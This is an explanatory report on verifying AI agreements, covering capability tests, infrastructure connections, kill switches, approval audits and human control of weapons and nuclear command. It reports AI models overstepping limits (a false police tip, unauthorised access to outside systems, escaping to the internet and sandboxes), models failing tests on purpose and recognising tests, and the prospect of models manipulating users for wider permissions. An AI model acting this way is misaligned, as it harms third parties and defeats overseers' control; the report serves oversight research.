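Negotiators could set thresholds well below the level they fear. Judging by the ARC-AGI-3 results, the limit on the standard set-up would have to be about 70% to catch a model capable of 100% with the best set-up. The margin would also have to allow for growth between tests, since Anthropic's best internal model gained 10.5 index points between August and November. A margin makes it somewhat easier to show that a capability is absent, because testers only have to rule out a more modest level of performance. However, the rule would also restrict some harmless models. A margin is little use against a model that fails on purpose, because its score could be any distance below its real ability. Negotiators also cannot agree on the size of a margin without a unit to measure it in.

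The most direct way to deal with models that recognise tests is to examine their internal activity. Researchers can look for patterns that accompany this recognition, suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. In time, such methods might also help to show that a model lacks an ability. However, they require access to the model's weights, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not think they are good enough yet for one party to prove anything to another.

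Forecasts could help with worn-out tests and with gains after a test, because an agency could prepare harder questions before it needed them. Kaplan notes that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Epoch AI makes what it calls a naive forecast by extending the trend in its index. But a forecast made from OpenAI's losses in 2022–2025 would have understated the later pace by a factor of seven. Predicting a score is also easier than predicting what a model with that score will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

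Slower development would give evaluators time to catch up. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A wait after training would be more useful to inspectors, because they would have a finished model to test. In six weeks, fifty people working full-time could make the 300 five-day attempts needed for a 1% threshold on the grid task.

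Extra time helps most with finding good set-ups, replacing worn-out tests and keeping up with changes to a model. Time alone does not make it possible to prove that a model lacks an ability, stop a model from recognising tests or provide a unit for measuring ability, though researchers could use it to work on all three. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused progress may also build up during a slowdown. If developers keep finding better training methods that a limit prevents them from using, the first company to break the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly. The agency might then have to check several years' worth of new abilities in a few months, using tests designed for the old ones.

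## Checking what an AI system is connected to

An inspector can find out whether a model can open a circuit breaker without knowing how capable the model is. The answer depends on network cables, user accounts and software settings, which anyone with the right access can examine directly. The sample declaration had two lines about connections: model A reads grid data and cannot send commands, and an engineer approves every command model B proposes. Neither line gives an inspector much to check. A fuller entry for model B would cover six points.

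| Point to record | Invented entry for model B | Where an inspector would look |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and networks it can reach | The grid database, a weather service and the queue of breaker commands, but not the internet | Network settings and traffic |
| Authority to read or write | Reads the database and the weather service, writes to the queue | Account permissions |
| Speed and reversibility | A breaker opens 2 seconds after approval; closing it again takes 5 minutes | Equipment records, and a trial on a spare breaker |
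| Human approval | One engineer approves each command | The approval screen and its log |
| Links to other AI systems | Receives demand forecasts from model A | Data passing between the two models |
| Services that use the same model | Three control rooms and a maintenance firm | The developer's customer list |

Model A cannot send commands, as the operator declared, but it is linked to model B, and a false forecast from A could lead B to propose a harmful command. Inspectors therefore have to trace whole paths to the breakers, including those that pass through another model.

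Read access can also be dangerous. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a power grid whose operators use an AI assistant only for advice. An attacker corrupts a source that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator short of time carries it out. The assistant has no access to the equipment, so an inspector who listed only what it can write to would miss the danger.

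Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects beyond the equipment itself. An engineer can restore power by closing a breaker after five minutes, but by then a glass furnace may have cooled too far to save.

The last row of the table matters because one fault in a model can reach every service that uses it. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models can spread failures between systems with no physical link, so a map of power lines and pipes would not reveal the risk. The row shows only the number of connections, not whether each control room could manage without the model.

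### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, offer a framework for deciding which connections to allow. They address loss of control, which roughly means that people can no longer direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They think researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to this, so they focus on three things outside the model that people can already decide: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

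An organisation should first decide whether the AI system will be used in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. A system used in a control room is clearly high-stakes, while one that drafts the operator's newsletter is high-stakes only if it runs on the same network. The organisation should then look for failures that could spread through connected systems, partly by having people deliberately attack the system.

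Stix and colleagues propose that the organisation ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then consider every action the affordance makes possible, including harmful ones. Model B needs the command queue and may need a weather forecast. It does not need a web browser to get the forecast, and a browser would also let it fill in forms and send messages.

Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that each user gets only the authority the task requires. If model B manages one district, its account should not work in any other. The organisation should weigh the benefits against the risks before letting the model act with less supervision.

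Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions. An inspector should therefore ask who can widen the model's access, and whether that person needs a colleague's agreement. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen access even without manipulation, so an accurate map of the system's connections may well be out of date within months.

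The framework advises organisations that want to limit their own systems, and an inspector cannot assume that a state wants to do this. It also covers only the affordances people know about. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test used a route that nobody had meant to give them. The declared list of affordances for a model above X is therefore a minimum.

### What a single coupling score hides

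An agency with thousands of control rooms to watch might like to rank them by one number. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an "infrastructure coupling coefficient" (ICC), which is the product of three scores between 0 and 1:

ICC = E × D × P

E stands for how far AI has penetrated energy infrastructure, D for dependence on data infrastructure, and P for how deeply AI is embedded in physical systems. Nogay multiplies the scores because overall coupling stays limited if any of them is close to zero. The coefficient is 0.75 for smart grids, 0.80 for manufacturing and 0.50 for finance, but Nogay calls these values illustrative, not measured, and does not break them down into the three scores. The coefficient is meant for judging whether AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity, not for inspections.

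Anyone who borrowed the formula would still have a problem, because multiplying the scores can give very different systems the same coefficient. Suppose one control room scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45. Both have a coefficient of 0.162. In the first, the AI handles nearly all the data but few physical controls, while in the second it has moderate links everywhere. Inspectors would need to look at different things in each, but they couldn't tell that from the coefficient.

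A system with a low coefficient can also be very dangerous. A trading system that scores 1 for data and 0.1 for each of the other two gets 0.01, although it could lose a pension fund's money in seconds. Because the scores are multiplied, errors compound, and an assessor who sets each score 10% too high gets a result 33% too high. The coefficient also leaves out human approval, which a separate index of autonomy covers, and neither measure includes whether the system's actions can be reversed.

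Multiplying makes more sense for the steps in a chain. If the model proposes an unsafe command once in 1,000 times, and the safety software and the engineer would each approve half of such commands, then one command in 4,000 is both unsafe and approved. But this holds only if the steps fail independently, and an engineer who trusts the software may approve whatever it lets through. An agency would do better to keep the six points separate and set a limit for each.

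### Two cases from 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that models in their own research systems had done things online that they should not have. Both companies had good reason to want the restrictions on those systems to work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models that had access to real websites. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

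In the best-documented case, which began on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police web page. The model was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in or open accounts, give personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

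In Stix and colleagues' terms, the affordance was a live website with a working form, and the only limit on permission was a written list with a gap. A technical block on sending forms would have been safer and easier to inspect, because an inspector can test a block but has to guess how a model will interpret an instruction.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

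On September 20, an OpenAI research model practising web searches in training reached the public internet and used a public chatbot service. Its traffic should have gone to a stored, offline copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

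A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In the incident report that Prokerala quotes, OpenAI said its safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An agency could ask for these documents and test the claims in them, starting with any claim that a connection does not exist.

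By October 23 OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company first tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training. Monitoring now automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

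### How the IAEA checks a plant's design

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's declared connections against its real ones through a process called design information verification. The state sends the IAEA a description of each plant, including its layout, its capacity and the route that nuclear material takes through it. Inspectors compare this description with the actual pipes, tanks and machines. They start during construction, because concrete and radiation will later make some of the pipes inaccessible, and they return throughout the plant's life. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, they scanned pipework with lasers so that they could detect any changes in later scans.

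States once did not have to send the IAEA a plant's description until about six months before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly finished. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as the state decides to build. An AI agency could similarly ask to see a planned connection to a power grid before the operator switches it on.

During an unannounced inspection of Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, in January 2023, IAEA inspectors found two groups of centrifuges connected by pipes in a set-up substantially different from the one Iran had declared. Counting the centrifuges would not have revealed this. Dust samples taken the next day contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations while it was changing the set-up, and the IAEA increased its inspections at the plant.

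An inspector of AI systems would do much the same work, but would check accounts and network links instead of pipes. The main difference is that a network administrator can add a link from a desk, without the time and tools a plant operator needs to move a pipe.

### From the declared map to the network

An AI agency would begin with a declared list of connections, which no single party could complete. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers, companies that host models, deployers that offer them to customers, and users, and asks governments to make each of them secure the systems it controls. For the grid rule, the developer would list its customers, the host would list the accounts that use the model, and the grid operator would list the equipment those accounts can reach. If the host lists four accounts at the grid company and the company declares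 three, inspectors would start with that discrepancy.

Inspectors would then compare the map of connections with three kinds of evidence. Settings show which connections the system allows. Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, are often more revealing, because each one gives access to something and the operator may have forgotten why the model has it. Network traffic records show what the model actually contacted. The operator would need to explain any key with no declared use and any traffic to an address that is not on the map.

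An operator can be honestly mistaken about what its AI system is connected to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Such errors are most likely where two organisations' systems meet, because each may think the other has closed the connection. Checking the settings on both sides, or monitoring the traffic for an hour, would probably have revealed this error.

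None of this would reliably uncover what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, AI that staff use without approval or documentation. An engineer might paste an alarm log into a public chatbot and follow its advice. The operator's web traffic might reveal this, but if the engineer used a phone, inspectors would have to learn about it from the staff.

### Testing the boundary and the halt command

After comparing documents, inspectors should test the barriers. Logged in with the model's own account, they would try to reach things that the map marks as off limits, such as a harmless test server or a dummy breaker. They should not do this on a live grid, so the operator would have to provide an identical copy of the set-up.

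As with capability tests, if testers fail to get through the boundary, that proves only that those testers failed with those tools. OpenAI therefore had its strongest models attack its new training environment. Their findings, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, included escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that should confine a program), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. An agency testing the boundary around a strong model would probably need a comparably strong model of its own.

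Inspectors can also test whether the system for detecting unexpected connections works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The program then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Inspectors could stage one of these events without warning the staff and see who responds.

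The halt command needs a separate test. The kill switch failed during OpenAI's September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. A job needs permission from Control Room each time the model is to produce more output, and Control Room refuses once someone has marked the job as stopped. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that the delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it is working again.

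An inspector could verify most of this in an afternoon by ordering a halt, timing the last output, and then switching off the control system to see whether the models stop. The time people take to decide may be harder to reduce. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), under rules that OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm or pause the run. A model that takes one action every six seconds would take about six during a 35-second halt, but 600 during the hour these rules allow. Control Room's monitors can now pause some jobs without waiting for staff.

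Stopping a model does not cancel the commands it has already sent. If 50 approved commands are waiting in the queue when someone stops model B, the breakers may still carry them out. The operator therefore also needs a way to freeze the queue, and inspectors should measure how long it takes for both the model and the breakers to stop acting.

### Six seconds for each approval

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements for human supervision of an AI system. The system may run without routine human involvement, run while a person watches and can override it, need a person's approval for each action, or work on its own within goals and limits that people set. The paper regards the difference between the power to override and required approval as crucial, because if the person does nothing, the action goes ahead in the first case and stops in the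 second.

The grid rule requires approval, which is a drawback for jobs such as balancing loads within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave such jobs to automatic systems because people are too slow for them. The rule would require operators to give those jobs to systems below X.

Suppose the log in model B's control room records that one engineer approved 600 actions an hour, or 4,800 over an eight-hour shift. The engineer would have had six seconds, or less after breaks and phone calls, to read each command, check the state of the line and consider what else the breaker feeds.

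Some actions take longer than the average to review. If 30 of the 600 are difficult and take a minute each, they use up half the hour and leave about three seconds for each of the others. If every action needed a full minute of review, the control room would need ten engineers working without breaks, or 14 if each spent three-quarters of the time on approvals. An operator unwilling to pay for that many engineers could have the model propose fewer actions, or send the routine ones to a simpler system that the rule permits.

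An inspector also has to know whether the log counts clicks or commands. If the screen lets the engineer approve 50 commands with one click, approving 600 commands in an hour takes only 12 clicks, one every five minutes. A log of clicks would make this look like careful review, so the operator should record how long each command was on the screen.

Even slow approval may be careless, and an approval rate near 100% may mean that the model is excellent or that the engineer has stopped reading. Inspectors could tell the difference by planting wrong commands in a copy of the control room. If engineers refused 22 of 40, their estimated catch rate would be 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%. If one real command in 1,000 is unsafe, a shift of 4,800 commands would include about five unsafe ones, and at that catch rate the engineers would approve about two of them. The inspectors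 should mix the wrong commands into ordinary work at the usual speed, because an engineer who expects a test will read more carefully.

To check real use, inspectors would take a random sample of breaker movements and trace each one back to its proposal and approval. They would do better to sample from the equipment's records than from the model's, because a command that bypassed the approval screen might be missing from the model's log. At 600 actions an hour, day and night, a month's records contain 432,000 movements. If 1% lacked a proper approval, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such movement.

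A sample is useful only if the collection it comes from is complete. In its search for unauthorised access, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what models did, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it noticed that the search had missed another set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The later search is reassuring because it was so broad, but it relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another.

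### Connections that change in minutes

An AI system's connections are in one way easier to verify than its capabilities, because connections leave settings, credentials and logs that inspectors can examine. A model can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but its account on the command queue would still be there. Inspectors from two hostile countries should also reach the same conclusion from the same list of permissions, whereas they might get very different scores when testing the same model. Administrators can edit logs, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the records are protected. However, the agency can compare records from the developer, the host and the grid operator, who would all have to falsify theirs consistently to hide a connection.

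Keeping the conclusion up to date is harder. Developing a new ability usually takes some work, but an administrator can give an existing model a new permission in under a minute and withdraw it before the inspectors arrive. The operator should therefore send the agency a hash of the settings at random times each day. Inspectors would repeat the comparison and the boundary test if the hash changed without a declared reason, and after any new tool, new model version or change to the approval step. Random checks would still miss some very short connections, so the grid's own equipment should record every account that sends it a command.

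Connections are hard to check for personal agents, AI systems that act for one person through that person's own accounts, because so many people use them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Users make these connections at home, so no administrator approves them.

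If each of the 10 million Muse users connected five accounts, there would be 50 million connections. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need more than 400 working years. If one user in 100 changed a connection on a given day, 100,000 entries on the map would be out of date by the end of that day.

Sampling can detect common violations but will probably miss rare ones. If inspectors checked 3,000 random users out of 10 million and found no forbidden connection, probably fewer than about 0.1% of users would have one, but that could still mean 10,000 people. For the grid rule, one engineer who connected an agent to a control-room account might be enough to cause a blackout, and the sample would have a 0.03% chance of including that engineer. Checking everyone would require the agency to see which banks, doctors and employers millions of people use, and few governments would or should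 agree to that.

The agency should instead inspect both ends of these connections. At one end, a small number of companies run the agents and can set central rules on which kinds of account an agent may use. At the other, the grid's control rooms can refuse commands from any account or device not on an approved list. Inspectors could test both by trying to connect an agent to a dummy control room. These controls would not stop an agent from emailing bad advice to an engineer, but the engineer would still decide whether to act on it.

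## Checking AI in weapons and nuclear command

The hardest claim about coupling to check is that no AI system can authorise or carry out a nuclear launch. At a power grid, inspectors could read the permissions and logs, then try to break through the barriers on a copy of the system. No nuclear-armed state would let a rival do this to its launch system, because what the inspectors learned would also help the rival disable it.

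IAEA safeguards offer no precedent here because they cover nuclear material in peaceful use, not warheads or military command, and the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers leave out military sites. The nearest precedents are the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under the last of these, New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but had no access to the computers and radio links used for launch orders. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

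### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The presidents' statement does not define control or provide any way to check it.

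Other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Washington advocacy group Arms Control Association, compiles their wording. It lists no promise from Israel or North Korea.

| Who promised | What they promised | What it covers beyond the decision itself |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing explicit |
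| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in every critical action | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases | Informing the president's decision and carrying it out |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control | Weapons in general, with no detail on command |
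| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions stay under human control | Nothing explicit |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Informing and carrying out, through a 2024 summit document it endorsed |

The differences matter because a leader's decision depends on what the warning system reports. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. On a narrow reading of the 2024 pledge, a government could replace an officer like Petrov with an AI model and still comply, as long as its leader made the final decision.

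*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) finds that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. They all endorse keeping humans in the loop, but it is unclear how far they agree on what that means. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. He worries that AI that merges many sources into one picture of a conflict may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

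Even "in the loop" can be defined in different ways. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person in the loop must select and authorise each target, whereas a person "on the loop" can only override the system. Russia objects to using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. This objection may be convenient for Russia, but inspectors would face the same problem, because they cannot check compliance with a term that each side reads differently. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds that the lack of shared definitions is holding back common standards.

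No one verifies any of these promises. The fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the two presidents' November agreement on military AI will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. On December 4, at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

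### Finding the AI in a weapon

Conventional weapons are slightly easier to check, because an inspector can physically examine a drone. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) asks how inspectors could establish whether a device contains AI and which functions the AI could control.

Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, since AI could be hiding in any part they skipped. No military would agree to this, and inspectors might not understand the software anyway. Mittelsteadt's answer is to inspect only the parts that matter. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and firing, and each may run its own program. For a rule that a person must order every strike, the inspection would go as follows:

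1. The two sides agree which subsystem carries out the regulated function, in this case the one that releases the weapon. This becomes a "verification zone", which the owner opens to inspectors.
2. The owner may keep everything else closed, including the operating system. Inspectors treat these "quarantine zones" as if they contained AI.
3. Inspectors check whether the weapon-release subsystem itself contains AI.
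4. They trace every source from which it can take instructions. If an order to fire can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that AI controls the weapon. If orders can come only from a person, through parts that inspectors have seen, the drone passes.

The tracing is easier if all instructions must pass through one checkpoint, a short program that accepts some kinds of instruction and rejects others. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but accept the order to fire only from the operator. An operator who approved every set of coordinates within a second would still satisfy this check, so the check has the same weakness as the approval screen in the power grid's control room. Mittelsteadt also concedes that most existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, and that the change would have to come gradually, with new designs.

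A cruder method is to open the device and look for AI chips. A military might accept this more readily than a code inspection, because inspectors would learn less about the device's design from its circuit board than from its code. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and they may be enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt expected the method to become more useful, citing a McKinsey forecast that 70% of the chips in AI systems would be specialised within five years. Since then, manufacturers have built AI circuits into the main processors of ordinary phones and laptops, so finding such a circuit reveals little about what a device does. Mittelsteadt recommends using the method only to decide which devices need closer inspection.

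Both methods describe the drone on the day of the visit. To find out whether its software changes afterwards, Mittelsteadt suggests three techniques:

- Inspectors could record a hash of the code and compare it at the next visit, or fit a device that computes and broadcasts the hash at intervals. The device would have to read the program that is actually running, because the owner could keep an approved copy in storage. A drone that broadcasts also gives away its position.
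- The owner could scramble the code so that it runs normally but nobody can read it, and inspectors could keep a copy for comparison. In 2021 the best scrambling took about a day to undo.
- A sensor could pick up the faint radio emissions that a computer gives off as it works, known as Van Eck radiation, and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In a study of a similar system, researchers detected malware more than 99% of the time.

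The emissions sensor doesn't need access to the code, but it would probably be the hardest check to get a military to accept. Armed forces shield sensitive computers because these emissions can reveal what a machine is processing. Wear in the circuits, nearby power lines and radar jamming also change the pattern of emissions. If these caused a false alarm in one drone out of 100 each day, inspectors responsible for 1,000 drones would have to re-examine ten every day.

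Hashing has had the most lasting influence, and later proposals for verification in data centres rely on it heavily. It suits a model that stays the same for months better than a weapon whose owner may rewrite its software every week in wartime, because each update changes the hash and inspectors must then check whether the new version still complies.

### Why missiles were easier

The X-ray checks at Votkinsk under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty worked because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 differed physically. Their first stages looked nearly the same from outside, but their second stages differed in size. The Americans could also ask to look inside up to eight canisters a year. At former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister. The two missiles produced different neutron patterns because an SS-20 carried three warheads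 and an SS-25 only one.

These measurements remained useful after the inspectors left. To turn an SS-25 into an SS-20, Soviet engineers would have needed a different second stage and a place to build it, and American inspectors monitored the gate of the factory that assembled both missiles.

Two attack drones can have the same camera, chip, radio and warhead, yet one waits for an operator to confirm each target while the other fires as soon as its recognition program's confidence score passes a set threshold. The difference may be a single line in a settings file, so X-rays and scales would give identical results for both. An inspector could read the file, but the owner could replace it after the inspector left. A one-gigabyte update takes about 80 seconds over a 100-megabit connection, and the owner can send it to thousands of drones at once.

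Physical inspection would still settle some cases. A drone without a radio receiver cannot receive an operator's confirmation after take-off, so either someone chose its target earlier or it chooses one itself. Finding a receiver would prove much less, because the drone may be able to fire without a signal.

Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator, who considered verification adequate if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Rebuilding a force of SS-20 missiles would have taken years, so even slow inspections could meet this standard. With drones, an attack might be the first sign of a violation. Mittelsteadt reasonably replies that imperfect checks can still deter a government that isn't sure it would escape detection, but that is a much weaker assurance than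 the missile inspectors could give.

### The Oxford assessment

Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, have since compared several kinds of AI agreement and estimated how well states could verify each. They rate rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They expect the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. They conclude that detailed regulation of how mobile AI devices behave faces technical limits and, in sensitive fields such as weapons, severe political barriers.

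A drone is harder to monitor than a data centre, which stays in one place and whose owner can install monitoring hardware that both sides have examined. A drone has to be light, may fall into enemy hands, and goes where no inspector could follow. The same monitoring hardware might also help an enemy locate or jam it.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may need to cover even those uses. For nuclear command, these assumptions describe the problem without exaggerating its difficulty. The assessment doesn't rule out Mittelsteadt's narrower inspections of a single subsystem, but it gives little reason to expect governments to accept them soon.

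There is also no general treaty on autonomous weapons for an agency to verify. UN talks on them ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a weaker text, which left open whether any future rules would be binding.

Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of agreements politicians could consider, which helped make the 1987 treaty possible. Research on weapon inspections might therefore be worth funding even while no government wants the inspections.

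### Checking procedures

A state that won't let inspectors examine its launch software might still explain its launch procedure. American missile crews, for example, work in pairs, and both officers have to act before a missile can leave its silo. Two governments could exchange descriptions of each point at which a person must act, what that person sees, and how long they have. An agency could check the descriptions for gaps, such as a step that goes ahead unless someone objects. It could learn what the rule is and whether it matches the public promise, but it could not confirm from the descriptions alone that crews follow the rule or that the equipment enforces it.

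For conventional weapons, a state could go a little further by recording who approved each strike and filing a hash of every record at the time. If a dispute arose later, the state could open selected records, and inspectors could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them. The inspectors would learn that the system had recorded an approval, but not whether the operator had looked at the target or whether the state had left other strikes unrecorded.

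The hardest procedure to assess would be one meant for use after a country's leaders are dead. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a first strike destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. A government could truthfully say that such a system has a human in the loop, but the outcome would depend on a few people with almost no information except what they got from the machine.

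### Watching exercises

An exercise tests people as well as rules. Observers could watch officers receive a false warning from an AI system and see whether they question it, how long they take, and whether the order stops if they do nothing. This is similar to testing a grid operator with planted wrong commands. If officers rejected all of 20 false warnings, and the trials were independent, observers could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 14%. That is a loose limit for a mistake that could start a nuclear war, and the officers would know it was an exercise.

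States are unlikely to let rivals watch their real command posts, so the first joint exercises would probably use an invented country and an invented warning system. These could usefully expose disagreements about what human control means, but they would provide no evidence about either side's actual system. Even a state's own exercises have limits. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis.

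### Separating the hardware

Launch equipment that no AI system can physically reach would give stronger assurance. Mittelsteadt's method would apply if states built the final launch switch as a separate unit, with no data connection and a lock that two people have to turn. An inspector could examine this unit without seeing the warning system or the war plans. In a related proposal, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for the major nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A software firebreak would be as easy to change as a drone's settings, so a physical one would be much better for verification.

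Inspectors would also need to know that every launcher has the approved switch. Suppose a country has 400 missile silos and has secretly altered 40 of them. By the sampling formula used for chips, inspectors would need to visit 29 silos at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered switch. If only one silo were altered, they would have to visit 380 for the same chance, and one launch might be enough to start a war. They could not inspect submarines at sea. Separation also does not protect against bad advice, since a leader who believes a false AI warning can turn the lock personally.

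Another physical option is to store warheads apart from missiles. An AI system that seized control of a missile could then launch it, but without a nuclear warhead. Inspectors could verify the arrangement without seeing any software, by adapting the methods they used to count warheads under New START. Governments that fear a surprise attack would object that separate storage could leave them unable to retaliate. Rushing to put the warheads back in a crisis might also look like preparation for war. Separate storage cannot work for submarines that must be ready to fire while on patrol.

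### Confidence-building without inspection

Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or setting up hotlines, reduce suspicion without proving compliance. The United States and its allies already promote voluntary guidelines of this kind on the military use of AI, which include keeping humans in the loop for nuclear decisions (Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*). Kimball would add a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any use of nuclear weapons.

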